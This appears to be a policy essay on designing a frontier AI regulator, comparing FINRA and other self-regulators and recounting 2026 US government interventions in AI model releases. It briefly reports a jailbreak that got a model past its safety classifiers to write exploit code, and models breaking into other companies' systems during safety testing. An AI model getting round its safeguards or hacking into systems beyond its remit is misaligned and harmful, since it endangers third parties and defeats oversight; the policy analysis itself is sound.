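In 2016 FINRA brought about 1,400 disciplinary cases, expelled 24 firms and barred 517 people from the industry. In 2020 it brought about 800 cases, expelled two firms and barred 246 people. The counts alone are not enough to tell whether brokers behaved better or FINRA looked less hard. FINRA's largest penalty, about $70 million in 2021, was against the trading app Robinhood, partly because Robinhood had used software to approve customers for risky options trading with little human checking.

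Many brokers with bad records stay in the business. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied FINRA's public database for 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7 percent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of the advisers who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. Past offenders were about five times as likely to offend again as the average adviser. Customers who win compensation don't always receive it. A group of lawyers who represent investors calculated that brokers had not paid $62 million of the compensation FINRA's arbitrators awarded in 2013, nearly a quarter of the total.

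FINRA also missed the two largest investment frauds of the 2000s. FINRA and the NASD had regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage, but his fraud was in his advisory business, over which FINRA had no authority. FINRA had a better chance of stopping Allen Stanford, who sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit through a member firm. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that its staff had received several warnings about Stanford from 2003 onwards and had not pursued them properly.

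The clearest case of capture occurred at the NASD. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement and to fill at least half its board from outside the industry, but only after the SEC, an outside agency with the power to investigate, forced it to.

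### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in Utah, for offences that included charging customers a $5,000 monthly account fee. Alpine appealed within FINRA and sued. FINRA then accused it of breaking an order to stop the conduct and began a faster proceeding that could have expelled Alpine before the SEC reviewed the decision.

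In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine before SEC review, but let FINRA's proceeding against it continue. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help a government agency but may not exercise government power without the agency's supervision. The court thought Alpine would probably win on this point, because an expelled brokerage might not survive until the SEC reached its case. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to take the case, which left the ruling in place and sent Alpine's other claims back to the trial court.

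One of those claims is that FINRA's officials are really federal officers, whom the president must be able to control. *Slaughter* may have strengthened that claim. A private AI regulator with binding powers would invite the same lawsuit, so creating one would be a risky way to escape the president's authority.

In 2020 Congress created a private authority, modeled on FINRA and overseen by the FTC, to regulate safety in horse racing. A federal appeals court struck the arrangement down in 2022 because the FTC could not change the authority's rules, and Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. An AI statute would need to give the supervising agency a similar power, and the agency would need enough experts of its own to use it.

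### The audit regulator

Until 2002, American accounting firms largely policed each other through peer review. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a passing review about a month after the bankruptcy of Enron, the energy company whose false accounts Andersen had approved. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that sets auditing standards and inspects and disciplines auditors. Its main difference from FINRA is that the SEC appoints its board. Public companies pay for most of its budget through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm cannot weaken the PCAOB by withholding payment.

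PCAOB inspectors judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, though inspectors deliberately pick risky ones. KPMG tried to game the inspections by hiring PCAOB employees and obtaining confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, so its staff could tidy up the files first. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. AI developers would gain just as much from seeing a regulator's secret tests in advance, since they could train a model to pass them.

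The PCAOB is less independent than it looks. The Supreme Court weakened board members' protection from removal in 2010, and the PCAOB's chair resigned in July 2025 after a new SEC chair asked her to.

### The proposal for a Frontier AI Standards Body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his plan on July 14, 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a body modelled on FINRA, whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need top researchers and a lot of computing power.

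The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs of deception, and the body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on the tests relevant to national security. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its release in the United States. Hassabis suggested revising the tests about once a quarter. Developers would help write them at first, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in AI development.

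Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised the plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favored a stronger regulator, a federal agency like the FAA with the power, from its first day, to block a release.

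Brokers took 45 years to move from voluntary to compulsory membership, and Hassabis hoped AI companies would do so quickly. His plan has no equivalent of the trading discounts that drew dealers into the NASD, although large customers or insurers could create a similar incentive by insisting on tested models. Compulsory membership would also need an act of Congress, since an executive order alone could not make companies join.

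The administration was already working on a similar plan, for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report from the same week carried by Claims Journal. AI companies had complained about the government's ad hoc interventions in their releases that summer, and the plan would give them and Wall Street a larger role in setting standards. It was unclear who would fund the regulator or what the SEC would do. The SEC knows a lot about supervising FINRA but has no particular expertise in testing AI.

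### What became of the plan

Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation that summer, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had raised objections in a call with President Trump in the week of August 17. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), he argued that the body's appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach, but did not ask the president to drop the idea.

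On September 15 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. By late September the three planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to open a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* adds that the White House had told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

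The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how developers should fulfill their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself, which could duplicate the work of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. 李 reports that they did not expect Meta and many open-source developers to be among the first companies assessed. Candidates to lead the authority included former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, though the planners had not yet approached everyone on their list.

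By early December, the federal body did not exist and the companies had not yet opened their own. Six companies had instead promised the White House that they would hire external auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes the pledge as voluntary.

The planned authority would therefore resemble the voluntary NASD of 1939, but without a regulator like the SEC behind it. A developer that disliked its findings could leave. By contrast, INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, could rely on the NRC to shut down a dangerous plant.

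The lack of a government supervisor also creates an antitrust problem. Courts have protected much of the self-regulation in finance from antitrust suits because the SEC supervises it. Competing AI developers who agreed privately on which models may be released, or on slowing development, would have much less protection. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, but the case of the Nasdaq dealers shows that an industry body can tolerate collusion for years.

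### Five problems with copying FINRA

In July 2026 three policy specialists, two of them former federal AI advisers, raised five problems with the plan in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a body modelled on FINRA could be reasonable, but only if its founders solve these problems in advance.

**Independence.** Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the "issuer-pays" model of credit ratings. Investors once bought ratings to learn which bonds were safe. From the 1970s, the companies selling the bonds paid for the ratings instead, and a bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could hire another. The commission that investigated the financial crisis reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

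The comparison is only partly fair to FINRA, because its members must pay fees and cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. The NRC's industry fees are compulsory too. Industry money does the most harm when a company can choose its reviewer or stop paying, and members of a voluntary AI body could at least stop paying. FINRA also has thousands of members, so it can afford to lose one. An AI body might have five or six, and expelling one would cost it a large part of its budget.

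FINRA's majority of public governors offers some protection, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public governors gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

**Classified findings.** FINRA's examinations have never produced a national security secret, but an AI examination might find that a model can help design a weapon. A body with early access to every developer's models would also be a prime target for spies. If intelligence agencies took control of the work to protect it, the public could no longer see the results, but without the agencies' involvement the body might not test for the most serious dangers. Nguyen and colleagues want a small group with security clearances to advise on threats without writing the tests. The public would see ratings, developers would see confidential findings about their own models, and only cleared officials would see the most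 dangerous details. FINRA offers little guidance on handling such secrets, apart from the dispute over personal data in the Consolidated Audit Trail.

**Legitimacy.** Allied governments may not accept an American body funded by American companies as a regulator of their markets. The public may distrust a body that tests for cyberattack risks but ignores jobs and privacy. FINRA has never had to persuade foreign governments, because they regulate their own brokers.

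International accounting standards are a better precedent. According to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, professional bodies set up a committee to write the standards in 1973 and ran it like a club for decades. The SEC refused to recognize the committee's rules until it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's members gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. Gadinis uses this history to argue for an independent standards board for AI instead of an agency under the president. But that independence took 28 years to achieve and depended on pressure from a government regulator.

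**Access and talent.** FINRA can order a member to hand over its records, whereas AI companies decide for each release what outside testers may see, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Nguyen and colleagues want developers to promise money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. FINRA's experience supports this, although its access depends on the threat of expulsion rather than a contract. Nguyen and colleagues also worry that too few people outside the companies can test frontier models well. A private body can pay more than the civil service, but evaluators who hope to work for a developer later may go easy on it. They therefore want evaluators to have stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules.

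**Measurement.** FINRA can count a broker's capital and compare it with a legal minimum. AI testers have no agreed measure of danger, and models quickly become too capable for existing benchmarks. A developer may also change a model after it passes. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model at a single point in time. This helps with models that change, but a good process does not guarantee a safe result. Even well-defined measures can fail to reveal danger, as happened at Bear Stearns.

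To deal with the conflict of interest, Nguyen and colleagues would split the work among separate organisations. One, which would take no money from AI companies, would define "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that maintains AI benchmarks. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing the RAND Corporation, which has long done classified research, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

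The split would stop developers from buying easier standards, but it needs a steady source of neutral money, which the three do not identify. Congress could appropriate the money or impose a compulsory fee like the PCAOB's, which industry would still pay but no company could withhold.

### Private regulators with a government licence

FINRA is practically a monopoly. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed letting several private regulators compete. In their "regulatory markets", a government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show they know how to achieve it. Every AI company in the market must hire one of them. The regulators decide how to test and monitor their clients, and the government withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the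 target.

Hadfield and Clark hope competition will push the regulators to invent better and cheaper methods, which a government agency has little incentive to do. The scheme works only if the government can measure results. Governments can count car accidents, but a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would be rare, and a lenient regulator could look successful for years before one happened.

An independent verification organisation, a narrower version of the idea, is a private assessor that government approves to test AI models or audit developers. A prominent early plan was California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The original bill would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and withdraw approval from any body that lost its independence. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers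 a defence against some lawsuits over harm their models caused.

That reward could persuade developers to participate even without a licensing law. It also gives them a reason to seek a certificate that is easy to get, and people harmed by a wrongly certified model may be unable to recover their losses. Some bills in Congress also rely on private verifiers.

### How to stop assessors competing on leniency

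Competition can weaken government regulators too. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched its charter in 2007 to be regulated by the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency.

The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit, whatever the true level was. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 factories. For about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that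 a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

An AI law could use the same methods. Developers would pay into a common fund, the government would choose the assessor at random, and CAISI or another public laboratory would repeat some of the tests. Repeating an AI evaluation is harder than measuring smoke, but shared testing tools would make the results easier to compare. Random assignment would need enough competent assessors, and there may be only a few for frontier models.

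Taking the choice of assessor away from the companies being assessed is politically difficult. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a public board assign credit rating agencies to certain securities, but the final Dodd-Frank Act only told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Congress also made it easier to sue rating agencies over ratings in official bond documents. The agencies refused to let issuers use their ratings in those documents, the market for new asset-backed bonds began to freeze, and within days the SEC agreed not to enforce its requirement to include the ratings. If AI companies could not release a model without a certificate, the few assessors able to issue one could put similar pressure on a government that tried to make them liable.

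## Oversight of AI by the White House since 2023

While AI companies were planning their own standards body, federal officials began deciding when and to whom the companies could release their models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, and the White House persuaded OpenAI to delay the full launch of one of its own. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so officials relied on an executive order, export controls and talks with company executives. This oversight was far faster than rulemaking, but companies had no public rules on what the government would require.

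### The 2023 order and its repeal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but one provision applied directly to AI developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president steer industry toward national defence and collect information from it. A company that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its safety tests and how it protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. The order did not let officials block a model's release.

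Companies were sending reports by January 2024. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The order had lasted less than fifteen months. A finished rule would have stayed in force until the department repealed it, and repealing a rule takes more steps than revoking an order.

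For more than a year, the new administration mostly removed rules or, in a December 2025 order, targeted state rules. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced the end of a Biden-era export rule on AI chips and model weights, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

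In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company considered it too risky to distribute widely. It shared Mythos with companies and institutions for cyber defence through an invitation-only program called Project Glasswing. By early June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

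The announcement pushed the administration toward some kind of review. Officials disagreed about how strict the review should be and whether to make it mandatory, which delayed the executive order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

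Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the defence of government computers. It also gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well new models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government systems, would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

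Trump's order expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models, but this disclaimer applies only to the section on new models. Another section preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Project Glasswing partners. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked Fable 5's conversations for dangerous requests, such as help with a cyberattack, and passed them to an older, weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers from the American and British governments and private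 organisations had helped to attack these safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

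The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that all eight other models the company tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that American export controls could not remove from use.

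Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, but others can repeat its test fairly easily. A cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings, quoted by the free-market think tank R Street, agreed that Amazon's researchers had only asked "questions normal defenders would ask". The Commerce Department may have acted on too little evidence, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had waited too long for certainty.

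### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which sensitive goods and technologies need an export licence, usually by publishing lists. It can also send a company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without notice and comment.

These letters are common in the chip trade. Nvidia received some about its sales to China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Just Security says the letters normally concern particular customers and often come before a public rule, and it calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

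If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the department's regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, showing secret chip designs to a visiting foreign engineer could count.

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department's letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but barred foreigners from every country. The department did not explain what military intelligence use it feared. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology, but that statute does not settle whether using a model is an export.

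The main difficulty is the meaning of "release". A customer sends Fable 5 a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

Under the export rules, giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The department could reply that foreigners can copy a model through "distillation", in which they ask it a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But it is hard to see why the chance of laborious copying should matter more for a model than for other software.

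Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was less dismissive. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written the day before the letter became public, he found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggested that some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology, since the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. This theory avoids the problem with "release", because a user plainly receives an answer. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

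Rozenshtein also noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill extending export controls to the remote use of American technology. The House would probably not have needed the bill if existing law already covered such use. The Biden-era rule that Trump's officials abandoned in 2025 had put model weights on the control list, but it would have been poorly suited to restricting ordinary customers' use, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

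On June 23 the company Legion Legaltech sued the government in federal court in Washington. It argued that using a model through the cloud is not a release under the statute or the regulations. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some sanctions. Anthropic objected publicly but complied and negotiated.

The government lifted the controls a week after the suit, so it could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Such cases are hard to win anyway, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections that let judges strike down arbitrary decisions. A plaintiff generally has to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

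### How access returned

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could approve its users. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for any export of the models, "including deemed export". The department thus withdrew the restriction without giving up its legal theory.

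In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). These terms resemble the conditions of a licence, but they apply to one company and came from a private negotiation.

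Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and help from its staff.

The dispute had also shown that there was no agreed way to rate a "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack would take and how easily others could find the technique. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's discovery would have scored very low on the first measure. Someone other than the developers would need to check the scale, but it could give officials a consistent basis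 for deciding whether to act.

### GPT-5.6 and the disputed "green light"

OpenAI had been showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the Fable dispute. In late June two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit the launch to government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

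OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source said the administration had given the company a "green light", and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). The public therefore cannot tell whether the delay made the model safer.

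A White House official denied that the government had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This was legally correct, since no statute obliged OpenAI to wait. But according to Sacks, Anthropic had refused a similar request two weeks earlier, and the Commerce Department had then sent its letter. OpenAI had good reason to expect the same if it refused. Lutnick also reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6, which is hard to reconcile with the official's denial.

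### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework close to their 60-day deadline of August 1. On August 3, an official confirmed to CBS News that it was ready (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), and several companies reviewed it in Washington the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only companies that might take part would learn the details. The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments.

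The government has a fair reason to keep the tests themselves secret. Published tests would be easy to train for and might reveal what American intelligence knows about foreign hackers. But most of a framework is procedure, which does not need the same secrecy. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government should review powerful models and cites its long-standing controls on encryption. Officials published the key lengths above which a product needed review, so companies could work out their obligations, but kept the methods for assessing products classified.

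De Mooy asks for similar public limits on AI reviews, none of which would reveal test questions. For example, a developer should know in advance which abilities lead to a review. If the review period ends without a decision, the developer should be free to release the model unless officials can name a law that lets them stop it. Officials should give written reasons for any restriction, and another part of government should hear appeals.

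### The joint commitment and its auditors

The framework covers the last weeks before a release, but some of the most alarming incidents of the summer happened before then. Nolan (2026) reported that by August OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that a model had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A 30-day review before release would come too late to prevent such a break-in.

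On September 29 Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give their oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems. Outsiders will assess these controls, and an independent committee of each company's board will review reports on them.

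Trump called the commitment "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as "a start". Trump preferred self-policing partly because he thought outsiders would find such complex models very hard to examine. CAISI's work on GPT-5.6 suggests that outsiders can examine a model within weeks if its developer helps them.

Five of the six companies had made voluntary safety promises to the Biden White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched those promises. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI had the highest at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent. A company that protected its weights well without publishing the details would have scored badly, so the real record may be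 better. The public has no way to confirm that, though outside auditors could help.

The six companies have until December 31 to hire auditors, and they will choose the firms that judge them, as the factories in Gujarat originally did. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in who checks the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments and could gain business from stricter requirements for auditors, but the experience of Gujarat supports her concern. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

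### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, five days after the commitment, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

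Clayton is a sensible choice in some ways. He chaired the SEC during Trump's first term, so he knows how a regulator supervises a private body such as FINRA, and his current job gives him access to intelligence about foreign hackers. But a presidential task force has no legal power over companies beyond what its members' agencies already have. It can recommend a rule or coordinate a response, and the next president could dissolve it immediately.

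### The case for leaving oversight to the White House

The best argument for this approach is speed. The Commerce Department acted three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, while the FAA took more than four months to ground the 737 MAX after its first crash. If a new model let amateurs attack hospitals or power grids, even a few weeks of notice and comment would be too slow. The government also reversed its decision after 18 days, which is a short time for a company to win back a licence.

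Officials can also use secret information. The NSA knows a great deal about how foreign governments break into computers, and it can use that knowledge to test a model without making the knowledge public. A private standards body would struggle to get such information, and CAISI would need help from the intelligence agencies.

Another advantage is flexibility. Biden's order identified powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computing. Under Trump's order, the NSA director can base the threshold on what models can do and change it whenever the evidence changes. A regulator would probably have to amend a rule to do the same.

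Even some critics accept part of this case. The left-leaning Center for American Progress thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the center proposes that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

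### The case against it

Critics on both left and right argue that the administration has created a licensing system while denying it. The Center for American Progress calls the system "voluntary" in name only and says experts across the political spectrum regard it as licensing in practice. R Street objects to the intervention itself, arguing that all software has flaws that need patching and that the government should not be able to switch off a model whenever someone reports a flaw. The Center for American Progress is more worried about Trump having this power without limits or scrutiny.

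The dates support the complaint about secrecy. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models 52 days before officials finished the framework, and OpenAI received its request well over a month before. In June the only published text on reviewing models was Trump's order, which had no thresholds or criteria and called the review voluntary. By mid-October, four months after the letter to Anthropic, the government had not published a rule. The FAA also allowed commercial drone flights case by case before it had a general rule, but Congress had authorized it to do so.

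Favouritism is also hard to rule out when the government acts without published criteria. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable abilities.

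The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later weaken the suspicion that officials were simply punishing Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request and negotiated a delay, while Anthropic lost its product overnight. Officials may have had good technical reasons for the difference, or Anthropic's alleged refusal to cooperate may explain it, but outsiders cannot check either explanation without written reasons.

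The Center for American Progress also worries about the power to choose who gets early access. For instance, a president could approve his own party's committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the other party's. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect because the framework is secret.

A developer that thinks officials are wrong has little recourse. Anthropic did not know the details of what it was accused of when it shut down its models, so it could not have responded to the accusation. It had also let the government test Fable 5 before launch, but this did not protect the company three days after release. If cooperation brings no protection, developers have less reason to volunteer for a review. The FAA can ground an aircraft just as suddenly, but it publishes its airworthiness directives and has clear authority from Congress to issue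 them.

Large companies cope with this system better than small ones. Altman could discuss GPT-5.6 directly with the commerce secretary, and OpenAI could spare engineers to stay in Washington. A start-up might not know which tests its model would face, and Nolan reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the private rulebook. Companies that get early access to a model gain an advantage over competitors that do not, yet De Mooy found no published criteria for deciding who gets it.

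The restrictions also affected people who had no part in the dispute. Hospitals, banks and universities that had built services on Anthropic's newest models lost access without warning. Foreign customers learned that an American official could cut them off with a letter. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to develop AI under its own control.

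## AI regulators in the European Union and China

The European Union already has a statute on frontier models, the AI Act, and a permanent office to enforce it, as many critics of White House oversight want. The EU took more than five years to get from the first draft of the act to enforcement against model developers. China has no general AI law, but its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), writes binding rules for particular kinds of AI within months. Its main rules for chatbots went from draft to final text in three months.

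### An office inside the Commission

The AI Act became law in August 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the parts that cover general-purpose models and created the AI Office to do this. The Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission. The Office has no board of its own, and any fine is legally the Commission's decision.

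The Office can therefore draw on the Commission's long experience of fining large companies under competition law. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another digital law in July 2026. There is no evidence yet that trade has influenced an AI case, but a separate agency would at least not have to weigh tariffs against safety.

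National authorities enforce the rules for most uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. The EU's AI Office alone oversees general-purpose models. It also oversees products that developers build on their own general-purpose models, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

### What the Office can demand

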